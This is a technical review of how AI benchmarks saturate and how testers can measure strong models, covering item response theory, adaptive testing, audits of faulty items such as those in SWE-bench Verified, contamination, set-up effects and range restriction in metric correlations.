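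Zhou and colleagues measured how much room an item has left by its local efficiency headroom, the slope of the item's curve at the ability of the best model tested. A steep slope means a slightly better model would pass noticeably more often. Most items had low headroom. GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, had the least on average, and GPQA Diamond had the most. But headroom depends on which model is currently best, and GPQA Diamond has since saturated too.

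The study also tested whether choosing better items would improve the ranking of strong models. It compared the results with a ranking from two public leaderboards where people vote on models' answers. The published correlations are consistent with a comparison of seven strong models, which makes 21 pairs. All 41,871 items together ordered 13 of the 21 pairs as the voters did, little better than chance. The 1,000 items with the most Fisher information matched the voters on 20 pairs, while random sets of 1,000 did no better than the full collection.

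Picking items by discrimination worked badly, and the strong models' scores on the chosen items hardly differed. By the formula, an item with discrimination 2 gives four times as much information at its own difficulty as one with discrimination 1, but its curve flattens sooner, so it gives less two units above that difficulty (0.07 against 0.10). The most discriminating items in an easy benchmark can thus be very good at separating weak models from strong ones and still give little information about which strong model is better. The 20 out of 21 may overstate how well the method works, because the researchers ranked only seven models and had calibrated the items on those same models.

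*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) introduces ProofGrid, a test designed with difficulty in mind from the start. In its 15 tasks, models write, check or repair logical proofs, and a program checks the results. It separates middling models well. On MATH 500, a set of competition problems, GPT-4.1 scored 87.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91% and DeepSeek 3.1 91.5%. On one ProofGrid proof-writing task, the same three scored 35%, 94% and 49%. Compression near the maximum accounts for only part of the difference in spread between the two tests. If each test consisted of equally hard items with discrimination 1, the lowest and highest scorers would be 0.4 units of ability apart on MATH 500 and 3.4 apart on the proof task.

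Harder tasks leave little room to distinguish weak models. On another proof-writing task, o3 scored 22% and o4-mini 6%, so any model that does worse than o4-mini must score between 0% and 6%. No single task separates models across the whole range of ability, which is a good reason to include both easy and hard tasks in a suite.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou distinguish ceiling saturation, when the best two or three models score about 95% or more, from discriminative saturation, when most models score above 90%. They argue that only discriminative saturation makes a benchmark obsolete. That seems right for a broad survey of models, but ceiling saturation is enough to make the test useless to a developer choosing between the top two.

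### Choosing the items for each model

An adaptive test gives each model the items that are most informative about it. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, calibrated six benchmarks on 102 models and then tested six other models at 61 to 94 points during their training. After each answer, the program re-estimated the model's ability and chose the unused item with the highest Fisher information at that level. With 50 items per benchmark, the results were:

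| Method | Error in predicted rank | Jitter between training steps | Agreement with training progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, plain accuracy | 15.2 | 19.1 | 0.62 |
| Random items, estimated ability | 11.1 | 15.7 | 0.69 |
| Chosen items, estimated ability | 8.8 | 6.5 | 0.86 |

The rank error is the average distance between a model's predicted rank and its actual rank on a different benchmark of the same capability. Most of the improvement in rank error came from estimating ability instead of counting correct answers, while choosing the items reduced the jitter most. With 500 items, the rank errors nearly converged, at 9.1, 8.4 and 8.3.

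The adaptive test also remained useful for longer. During the last 30% of one model's training, its accuracy on 500 random items from HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday reasoning, showed no clear trend, while its estimated ability on 500 items chosen by the adaptive test continued to rise. Average accuracy can therefore stop showing improvement while the benchmark still has items that can measure it. However, this model had 7 billion parameters and was far from the strongest of its time, and HellaSwag still had items hard enough for it.

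In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a pool of more than 3,000 models and stopped each test once the standard error fell below a set level. On HellaSwag they needed an average of 41 of the 5,600 items. On WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, two models both scored 83.3% but had estimated abilities of 1.2 and 0.6.

The first model came out ahead because the harder WinoGrande items were also the more discriminating ones. In the two-number version of the theory, if both models have answered the same items, the estimate depends only on the total discrimination of the items each one passed, so passing harder items doesn't in itself raise it. Allowing for guessing, as Li and colleagues did, reduces the credit for a correct answer to an item that looks too hard for the model.

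*Position* (2025) objects that the chosen statistical model defines ability in this sense, so readers can easily misinterpret a difference in ability between two AI models with equal accuracy. The best reply is evidence that ability estimates predict results on other questions. Li and colleagues ranked models on two halves of WinoGrande, and the rankings correlated at 0.981 when based on ability and 0.943 when based on accuracy. Between GSM8K and a separate set of elementary mathematics questions, the correlation was 0.738 for ability and 0.504 for accuracy. So the reordering is probably not just noise, although agreement between similar tests doesn't establish that either measures what its name suggests.

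Short adaptive tests work for safety benchmarks too. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten chosen items reproduced the full rankings on three refusal benchmarks, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. With 50 items, random selection estimated the full scores at least as well as adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks.

Adaptive methods have a drawback for anyone who also uses the test to flag failures. Li and colleagues discarded items that were answered correctly more than 95% of the time. A tester who wants to catch broken models should keep some of these easy items and give them to every model.

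### Too few models to calibrate on

Human exams often have thousands of test-takers, but a new AI benchmark may have results from only a dozen models. In the best case, where the tester knows every model's ability exactly and each one matches the item's difficulty, the estimated difficulty of an item with discrimination 1 has a standard error of 2/√M, where M is the number of models. That is 0.58 for 12 models, 0.20 for 102 and 0.09 for 500. Real errors are larger, especially for the hardest items, because only the few best models have abilities near those items' difficulty. The information curve is therefore least certain at the top of the scale, the part a tester needs for judging strong systems.

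Estimates of item difficulty are largely stable when enough models are tested. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) estimated the difficulty of the 14,042 questions in MMLU, a broad knowledge test, on two separate groups of 500 models, and the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.992. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four estimation methods, including a neural one of the PSN-IRT type, under 18,000 simulated conditions. The classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The methods that could handle the size sometimes gave unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or their abilities were not normally distributed.

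This weakens the detailed results of Zhou and colleagues, who estimated four numbers per item from 12 models. They checked stability by refitting on random subsets of the items, and the new difficulties correlated with the originals at 0.74 to 0.95, but every refit used the same 12 models. Their broad finding, that most items were too easy for the best models, is less fragile because it agrees with the raw scores.

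A partial remedy is to add a prior, an assumption that extreme values are unlikely. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and picked the 25 most discriminating items in one half. On AdvBench, the selected items kept 28% of their discrimination in the other half without priors and 68% with them.

Two papers have also tried to get more information from each model by using the probabilities it gives to the answer options. A pass/fail record treats a model that gave the correct option a probability of 55% the same as one that gave it 99%. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) fitted item curves to the probability of the correct option. In its simulation, two models were enough for a reliable calibration, while pass/fail results required 30 to 60 times as many. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also used the probabilities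 of the wrong options. Across 189 models and 31,554 items, this predicted unseen results better than statistical models based only on whether answers were right or wrong.

The simulation with two models assumed noise of only 0.01 in each probability. Many reasoning models work through a problem before answering, and many companies don't release answer probabilities, so testers of the strongest systems often have to estimate a pass rate from repeated attempts. For an item that a model passes half the time, reducing the noise to 0.01 takes 2,500 attempts.

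Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, combined probabilities with pass/fail results, so that models without published probabilities could still be placed on the scale. In their simulations, adding 50 models with probabilities to 100 with pass/fail results improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 with pass/fail results. But adding a few models with pass/fail results to a group with probabilities made the estimates worse at first, because the method gave the noisier pass/fail data equal weight. For 22 real models with both kinds of record on MMLU, the pass/fail results tended to give higher ability estimates, partly because a model scores a full point whenever it gives the correct option the highest probability, even if that probability is well below 1. A tester who mixes the two has to check for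 such a shift, or the ranking will partly reflect which kind of record was published for each model.

Another approach, used in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025), is to predict an item's difficulty from its text, which avoids calibrating it on many models. This would be especially useful for new items that no model has answered. But when Zhou and colleagues gave their network the meaning of each question instead of an arbitrary label, its predictions got slightly worse. They concluded that questions with similar content aren't necessarily similar in difficulty.

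### More than one kind of ability

The methods above usually place all models on a single scale. If a test measures two abilities, one model may be better at the first and another at the second, and their scores on that scale then depend on how many items test each ability.

A single scale of ability fits safety benchmarks poorly. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained 47% of the variation in models' abilities across their eight benchmarks, and three factors explained 77%. An overall estimate of "safety ability" would hide a trade-off, because models that did well on refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a benchmark that rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful (correlations of −0.67 to −0.77).

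Even one benchmark can measure a mix of abilities. Takayama and Shimizu examined MMLU subject by subject and found that a single component accounted for 64% of the variation in the item correlations in high school psychology, compared with 26% in abstract algebra. A single ability is therefore a reasonable summary for the psychology questions but a doubtful one for the algebra questions.

The usual answer is to fit several abilities at once. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes this method, in which a surface replaces the item curve and strength in one ability can sometimes make up for weakness in another. It requires more data, and Hofmann and colleagues got worse results with several dimensions than with one per benchmark. A simpler precaution is to check whether the single line fits. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*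 (2026) uses inversion rates, which measure how far the results depart from one consistent ordering of models and items. If these rates are high, the tester should split the test by topic before reading a valid range from it.

### Beyond the hardest item

No statistical method can add information that the items don't contain. Once a model's ability is well above the difficulty of the hardest items, each further unit of ability divides the information they provide about it by about 2.7 (for items with discrimination 1). As with a full score on the mini-NART, passing every item sets only a lower limit on ability. Software still reports a finite estimate for a perfect scorer because it uses a prior, so the estimate depends partly on what that prior assumes.

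A test may have unsolved items and still run into this problem. Hofmann and colleagues point out that every item that no calibration model passed gets the same maximum difficulty. The adaptive test soon gives a stronger model those items, but has no estimate of which are harder. They recommend recalibrating regularly with new models. This helps if the unsolved items differ in difficulty; otherwise, the test needs harder ones. New items can go on the existing scale if some models answer both the old and new items. The Epoch Capabilities Index similarly puts many benchmarks on one scale.

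A calibration goes out of date sooner when models improve faster. Li and colleagues calibrated a science benchmark on models released before May 2024 and tested it on 322 later ones. At their strictest precision setting, the average error in ability rose from 0.08 to 0.13, which is still small. But most models on the public leaderboard they used were far from the frontier, so the result is weak evidence about a new model that is stronger than every model in the calibration group.

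## Checking whether the last lost points are the test's own faults

When every strong model fails an item, the item may be too hard for them or faulty. A faulty item may have a wrong answer key, several defensible answers, or a checking program that rejects correct work.

### Why faults matter most near the top

Suppose 25 of the 500 answer keys in a multiple-choice test are wrong. A model that always answers correctly fails those 25 questions and scores 95%. Weaker models fail most of them too, but sometimes make a mistake that matches the wrong key. With four options per question, and mistakes spread evenly over the other three, the results are:

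| True accuracy | Score on the test | Items failed | Failures due to wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57.7% | 212 | 10% |
| 90% | 85.7% | 72 | 34% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 30 | 84% |
| 100% | 95.0% | 25 | 100% |

These faults matter little when choosing between models that score near 60%, but when a model scores 99%, most of the apparent mistakes its developer studies are errors in the test.

In this example, the wrong keys shrink every gap between models by about 7% but do not change their ranking. This no longer holds if some models have seen the keys in training. A model that has memorised every key scores 100%. A model that is right on only 97% of the questions but has learned 20 of the 25 wrong keys scores about 96%, which is higher than the score of a model that never makes a mistake.

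Akhtar and colleagues estimate the ceiling using the best score so far, which avoids the work of an audit. Here that estimate would be too high if the top-scoring model had memorised answers, and too low if no model had yet come close to 95%.

### How to audit the failures

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave each question to several leading models. To keep the work manageable, they inspected only the questions where at least one model's answer differed from the answer key. They corrected wrong keys and removed badly written questions. Their count of faults is a lower bound, because the method misses any faulty question on which all the models match the key.

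To estimate the ceiling, a tester therefore has to look at some of the passed items too:

1. Run several strong models, preferably from different developers, and list every item that at least one of them fails.
2. Have experts solve the listed items without seeing the key or the models' answers, then compare.
3. Have them do the same for a random sample of the items that every model passed.
4. Estimate the ceiling from both counts, correct or remove the faulty items, and rescore every model.

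In the 500-item example, suppose the models fail 70 items between them, and the experts find that 20 of those have wrong keys. The experts also check one in five of the other 430 items, 86 in all, and find one more wrong key. That suggests about five wrong keys among the 430 passed items and a ceiling of 95%. But finding one in a sample of 86 is compatible with anything from one to 25 wrong keys among the passed items, so the ceiling could be between 91% and nearly 96%.

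For coding tests, an easier first check is to run the reference solution through the grader. ProgramBench asks models to rebuild 200 existing programs from their documentation and a compiled copy. Anthropic dropped 34 of the tasks because the original program scored below 90% on the hidden tests, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

The audit has to cover every model in the comparison. On DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, Anthropic reviewed failed attempts and concluded that hidden tests had rejected valid work by Fable 5.1. That is probably true, but rival models may have lost points in the same way. A developer who restores points only to its own model biases the ranking.

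### What the main audits found

The best-known audit, now mainly of historical interest, is *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024). Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts check 5,700 questions, 100 from each of the test's 57 subjects, and estimated that 6.49% of the whole test was faulty. The faults were spread very unevenly across subjects. In virology, 57% of the sampled questions were faulty, and about a third had the wrong answer marked as correct.

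Removing the faulty virology questions moved Llama 3.1 405B from 16th place to a four-way tie for first. Only 43 questions remained, so the four leaders, at 93%, were one question ahead of the three models at 91%. The audit showed that the old ranking was unreliable, but 43 questions are too few to establish a new one.

Some models did at least as well on the faulty law and logic questions as on the sound ones, which Gema and colleagues read as possible memorisation. On the law questions, models may also have done well without memorisation. A question that doesn't name the jurisdiction is faulty, but a model can still guess that the writer meant the United States.

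Auditors make mistakes too. Gema and colleagues measured agreement between annotators in five subjects and found that it ranged from 0.64 to 1.0, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Vendrow and colleagues rechecked 100 of the same mathematics questions and found one where an expert had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

Their own audit, from early 2025, covered samples from fifteen older benchmarks. Of 300 questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, they removed 26 and corrected one. The 24 models averaged 10.1 errors before the cleaning and 5.2 after it, so the 27 faulty questions accounted for only about five errors per model. A model with no errors of its own would have scored about 98%, compared with 91% if it had failed every faulty question. Models can pass some faulty questions because an ambiguous question often has an obvious intended reading. The auditor should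 therefore record whether a competent solver would pass each faulty item anyway.

The share of errors caused by faults in the test ranged from 77% on SVAMP, another set of maths word problems, to 5% on MMLU's high school mathematics, so no standard allowance for label noise would fit both. On the 268 cleaned high school questions, o1 at high effort made one error and Llama 3.1 405B made 28, a difference too large to dismiss as noise.

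Some of the remaining errors had a pattern. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to round up the result of a division even when it was already a whole number, for example answering 738 buses when exactly 737 were needed. It did this 20% of the time when the right answer was a prime number. These models are long out of date, but a developer who assumes today that the last 5% of lost points come from bad labels could miss the same kind of fault.

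For larger tests, experts can use statistics to choose which items to check first. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) fitted item curves to the answers of 114 models on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. They fitted each item twice, once assuming that an extremely strong model would always match the answer key and once assuming that it never would. If the second curve fits better, stronger models tend to match the key less often, which suggests that the key is wrong.

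Of the 200 items that the method ranked as most suspicious, 95% were mislabelled. A much simpler method, ranking items by how many of the ten best models disagreed with the key, reached 91.5%, so a tester who can't fit curves or would rather not loses little accuracy. The 95% may be too high, because GPT-5.4 judged the items by weighing the opinions of other strong models. A mistake that strong models share would make a correctly labelled item look suspicious and then lead GPT-5.4 to judge it mislabelled.

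In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) used statistics to flag suspect questions in nine benchmarks, and expert reviewers found that up to 84% of the flagged questions were faulty. AI agents can help review questions, but they miss many defects. In *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?*, agents identified the right cause for 35% to 60% of defects that the benchmarks' developers had already acknowledged.

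Wrong keys also help detect contamination, the leak of test material into a model's training, because a model that learned the task properly should not agree with them more often than similar models do. Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, which scores other models' answers, agreed with the detected wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have trained on overlapping data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to these benchmarks.

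### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

Each task in SWE-bench Verified comes from a real bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model is given the report and the code, and hidden tests written for the original human fix determine whether its fix passes. OpenAI released the set in August 2024 after engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers per task, and kept the best 500.

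Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found material faults in 59.4% of the tasks (about 82). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a detail that the description didn't mention. One task required a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

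If those 82 tasks cannot be solved by ability alone and all the others are sound, the maximum score is 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. This figure is rough because the audit left out the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably, and a model can sometimes guess an unstated requirement. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page earlier put the error rate at 5–10% but now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

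OpenAI's second reason was that models had been exposed to the tasks in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the model's written reasoning included the software version that introduced a parameter the tests required but the task description omitted. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the six-month rise in the record score.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact task details for some tasks. This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks before, but it doesn't measure how many points each model gained as a result.

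Testing models on new questions can measure the effect of exposure more directly. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, from 2024, compared scores on GSM8K with scores on newly written problems of matching difficulty. Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems, but many of the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Exposure can therefore change how models rank as well as inflate their scores.

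OpenAI concluded that higher scores on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflected meaningful gains in ability, and it stopped reporting them. This argument is convincing for models near 80%, but much less so for comparing a model at 30% with one at 60%, because the test's faults are too few to explain that gap.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that advice later in 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review with human supervision classed 27.4% of the 731 public tasks as broken, and that a separate panel with five engineers per task put the figure at 34.1%. In 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers judged the main fault to be tests that let incomplete work pass, which makes a task easier. Roughly another 25% had other main faults, mostly ones that could fail correct work.

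That would imply a ceiling of about 75%, but the best score had already reached 80.3%, so models must be passing some of the broken tasks by guessing or remembering what the tests require. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, classed 15–24% of the tasks as unsolvable, which puts the ceiling between 76% and 85%. Anthropic reports 81.2% for Fable 5.1, 80% for Fable 5 and 79.2% for Opus 5. These scores all fall within that range, so their order may depend mostly on how each model handles the faulty tasks.

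Faults in a test don't always change its ranking much. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 of Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on practical command-line work. Fixing the defects raised scores by up to 12 points, but the rankings of 19 agents before and after the fixes correlated at 0.958. This correlation is reassuring for a broad survey of agents but is weaker evidence about the order of the top few.

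### When the set-up changes the order

Two models can also change places when the questions stay the same. The Virology Capabilities Test is a set of multiple-choice questions, some with images, about work with viruses. Anthropic re-implemented it so that newer models could use their adjustable reasoning settings, and its September 2026 system card gives both sets of scores:

| Model | Old implementation | New implementation |
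|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

Opus 5 went from three points ahead to four points behind. Anthropic doesn't consider the changes meaningful, which is reasonable for its purpose because all four scores are more than twice the expert average of 0.221. But the test can't show that either model knows more virology than the other. Some of the change may be noise between runs, and we can't separate that from the effect of the new settings using these two sets of scores.

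Agents depend even more on their computing environment, because they install software and run programs as they work. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports results for one model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six settings for computing resources. The model scored 6 points higher with no limit than with the benchmark's recommended resources as a strict maximum.

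Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes, and the score changed by no more than noise. Beyond that, the agent began to solve tasks it couldn't solve before, for example by installing large software packages that had previously exhausted the memory. Loosening a strict limit therefore shifts the advantage from agents that use few resources to agents that use heavy tools. On SWE-bench, giving the agent five times the memory added only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about gaps below 3 points unless the set-ups are documented and matched, which seems a sensible minimum.

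Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since treated such problems as defects in the test. The release note for version 2.1 (Terminal-Bench, 2026) lists eight tasks with too few resources for at least one valid approach, and nine that had changed because of changes in outside software. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives every task eight hours, and the leading models now rarely or never run out of time. Sonnet 5 still sometimes does, after using more than three times as many tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) as Opus 5. Version 4.0 changed time, memory and processors together, so its results don't show how much the time limit alone had mattered.

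Refusals can have a larger effect than hardware. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic reports scores of 60.9% for Mythos and 55.8% for Fable on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with standard errors of up to two points each. A difference in ability can't explain that gap, and the safeguards probably account for most of it.

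The earlier Fable 5 shows how much a model's score and rank can depend on how testers treat refusals. Its safeguards blocked many science questions, and testers could either send those to the weaker Opus 4.8 or count them as failures. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the testing company Vals AI did both. On GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when refusals counted as failures.

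The higher score includes Opus 4.8's answers to blocked questions, and the lower score counts those questions as wrong, so neither measures what Fable 5 knows about science. The higher score is the better guide for customers whose software passes blocked questions to Opus 4.8, and the lower score is better for customers who would get no answer to them. Assessing what Fable 5 could do if its safeguards failed requires a run without them.

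## Checking the ranking of strong systems against an outside measure

A test can have sound items, top scores well below the maximum and score gaps too large to be noise, and still put the best systems in the wrong order. The gaps may come from something other than the ability the tester cares about, such as familiarity with the answer format. To find out, the tester needs an outside measure of that ability that is more trustworthy than the test, such as expert ratings or results on real work.

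Researchers often report a test's agreement with an outside measure as a single correlation across all their systems. A high correlation may show only that the test separates bad systems from good ones.

### How far a correlation falls among the best systems

Suppose the outside measure rises in a straight line with the test score, with some scatter around the line. If the correlation over all systems is r, the line accounts for a share r² of the variation in the outside measure, and scatter accounts for the other 1 − r². Now keep only a top group whose test scores have u times the original spread (standard deviation). The part due to the line shrinks to r²u², but the scatter stays the same size. The correlation within the top group is therefore

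r_top = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.9 and u = 0.2, the numerator is 0.18 and the denominator is √(0.19 + 0.0324) = 0.472, so the correlation falls to 0.38. Range restriction causes this drop even though the test is exactly as accurate for the top group as for everyone else.

| Correlation over all systems | Top group has half the spread | One fifth | One tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
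| 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.9 means that the test and the outside measure order about 86% of pairs of systems the same way. With a correlation of 0.38, they agree on about 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

The formula also gives a baseline for the correlation in the top group. If the observed correlation is close to the predicted value, the strong systems differ by less than the test's scatter. If it is far below, the test has probably stopped tracking the outside measure among strong systems. The tester can't trust the order in either case. Adding items can help only in the first, by reducing the part of the scatter that comes from chance.

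### Running the check

1. Choose the outside measure before looking at the test's ranking, and make it as close as possible to the decision at hand. It should not share items with the test, because leaked or memorised items would then raise both scores together.
2. Compute the correlation over all systems, and the share of pairs that both measures put in the same order.
3. Remove any systems that are far worse than the rest and compute both figures again.
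4. Repeat for a top group fixed in advance, such as the best ten, and compare the result with the formula.
5. Report every figure with its interval and the number of systems, along with a scatter plot.

For step 3, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, give a rule based on medians. Let s be the systems' scores on the outside measure. The median absolute deviation is

MAD = 1.483 × median(|s − median(s)|)

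and the tester drops any system whose distance from the median is more than 2.5 times the MAD. Take eight systems with human ratings of 71, 70, 69, 68, 67, 66, 64 and 40. The median is 67.5 and the MAD is about 3.0, so the last system is 9.3 MADs below the median and drops out. An ordinary standard score would have kept it, at 2.4 standard deviations below the mean, because the bad system itself inflates the standard deviation.

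The rule uses only the outside measure. If the test scores a system highly but people rate it as average, that is evidence of an error in the test, so the tester must keep the system.

The confidence interval for a correlation is wide when there are only a few systems. The usual way to calculate a 95% interval is to convert the correlation r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), add and subtract 1.96/√(n − 3), where n is the number of systems, and convert back. A correlation of 0.38 among ten systems has an interval from −0.33 to 0.82. Showing that a correlation of that size is above zero, with the usual 80% power, would take about 52 systems, and few fields have that many near the top.

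Noise in the outside measure lowers the correlation too. If only half the variation in human ratings among the top systems is real, even a perfect test would correlate with those ratings at no more than about 0.71. Evaluators can estimate this limit by splitting the raters in half and comparing the two groups' average ratings.

### Translation metrics and two bad systems

This problem is best documented in machine translation, because the field's annual conference, WMT, collects human ratings of many systems and checks automatic metrics against them. *Results of the WMT19 Metrics Shared Task* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2019) covered 233 systems in 18 language pairs. Across all 22 English–German systems, the long-standing metric BLEU had a correlation of 0.969 with human ratings. Among the best ten, the correlation was below 0.5, and among the best six or four it was negative. Ma, Wei and colleagues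 concluded that BLEU was no longer reliable for judging the best systems.

Mathur and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that much of the high figure depended on two very poor systems:

| Metric | How it scores a translation | All 22 systems | Without the 2 outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | word sequences shared with a human translation | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| TER | edits needed to match a human translation | 0.97 | 0.84 |
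| chrF | character sequences shared with a human translation | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| ESIM | a neural network trained to compare it with a human translation | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| YiSi-1 | similarity of meaning to a human translation | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| YiSi-2 | similarity of meaning to the original text | 0.92 | −0.01 |

The range-restriction formula accounts for the drops in correlation in this table for BLEU, TER and chrF if the remaining 20 systems have a little over a third of the original spread in human ratings. With that spread, YiSi-2's correlation should have fallen from 0.92 to about 0.64, but it fell to zero, with an interval from about −0.45 to 0.43. BLEU's scores probably had the same scatter as before while the quality gaps between systems were smaller, whereas YiSi-2 had separated one terrible system from the rest and carried no detectable information about the others. This difference was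 hard to see in the headline correlations, which were 0.97 for BLEU and 0.92 for YiSi-2.

Removing outliers can raise the correlation. For Gujarati–English, it raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97, because BLEU had given a poor system too high a score. Reporting only the second figure would have hidden that mistake, so the tester should report both.

Mathur and colleagues thought the data couldn't settle whether the metrics were worse at judging strong systems. They slid a window of four systems along the German–English ranking. For the systems ranked second to fifth, BLEU correlated perfectly with human ratings. Moving the window up one place, to the top four, changed the correlation to −1. Across the language pairs, correlations were unstable in any small set of similar systems, good or bad. Ma and colleagues had also noted that several language pairs showed no strong decline in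 correlation, and for English–Chinese it went up. The negative correlations among the top four are therefore weak evidence that the metrics judge strong systems less well.

A further analysis compared systems two at a time, in 1,362 pairs across all the languages. When BLEU showed a statistically significant gap of less than 3 points, human raters found no significant difference in more than half the pairs. At 3 to 5 points, they found none in about a quarter. Papers of the time usually reported gains of 1 or 2 points. For someone choosing between two systems, a table showing the chance that people will confirm a gap of a given size is more useful than any correlation. It also uses all the pairs, so it can work where the top group is too small to analyse separately.

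Translation researchers still use automatic metrics for quick results but not for the final ranking. The *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that its automatic scores may favour systems that produce several candidate translations and use a quality metric to pick one. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports the official results, which are based on deliberately harder test sets and human evaluation for half of the 30 language pairs.

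### Summarisation metrics at both ends of the scale

Researchers chose summarisation metrics using human ratings of summaries from 2008 and 2009 systems, which later systems outperformed. In *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range*, Peyrard (2019) asked whether the metrics would still agree on better summaries. No human ratings existed for those, so he compared five metrics with one another. He generated 160,523 summaries with an optimisation program that searched for high scores on each metric in turn, and kept those that beat a standard baseline on at least one metric, about 102 per topic.

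He measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of summaries that two metrics put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On the old summaries, τ ranged from 0.46 to 0.89. On the high-scoring ones, it ranged from −0.27 to 0.28, and six of the ten pairs of metrics had negative values. If metrics disagree that much, at least some must be far from human judgment, though this doesn't identify which.

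The way Peyrard selected the summaries probably exaggerates the disagreement between the metrics. Keeping every summary that scores well on at least one metric excludes those that score poorly on all of them. The metrics agree on the excluded summaries, so removing them lowers the correlation and can make it negative even if the metrics are related.

A reply the following year supports this suspicion. Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, averaged each summary's scores over all the metrics and cut the scale into three bands of equal width. On the same collection of topics, some of the τ values were:

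| Metrics compared | Whole range | Bottom third | Middle third | Top third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore and ROUGE-2 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| MoverScore and ROUGE-2 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

(ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 count single words and two-word sequences shared with a human summary, and ROUGE-L uses the longest run of words that appear in the same order. BERTScore and MoverScore compare meanings with the help of a language model.)

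Agreement fell in every band and was no lower in the top band than in the bottom one. Peyrard had anticipated the objection that narrow ranges lower correlations, and replied that his high-scoring range was about as wide as that of the human-rated summaries (38% of the full scale against 35%). That reply doesn't address the selection problem, which Bhandari and colleagues' equal bands avoid. But on a second collection, of news articles, agreement between MoverScore and ROUGE-2 was 0.29 in the bottom third, 0.39 in the middle and 0.24 at the top, so some metrics may lose slightly more agreement at the top.

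*Benchmarking Large Language Model Capabilities for Conditional Generation* (2023) also found, across tasks, that metrics agreed less when models performed similarly, whether they all did well or all did badly.

When an evaluation's ranking of strong systems agrees poorly with an outside measure, a useful check is to repeat the calculation on an equally wide band of middling systems. If agreement is just as low there, the narrowness of the band is the likely cause.

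### Reward models and an outcome that stops improving

A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to train the language model or to choose among its answers. Benchmarks for reward models test how often they prefer the better answer. The outside measure is how good the language model becomes after training, which is expensive to determine because each reward model requires its own training run.

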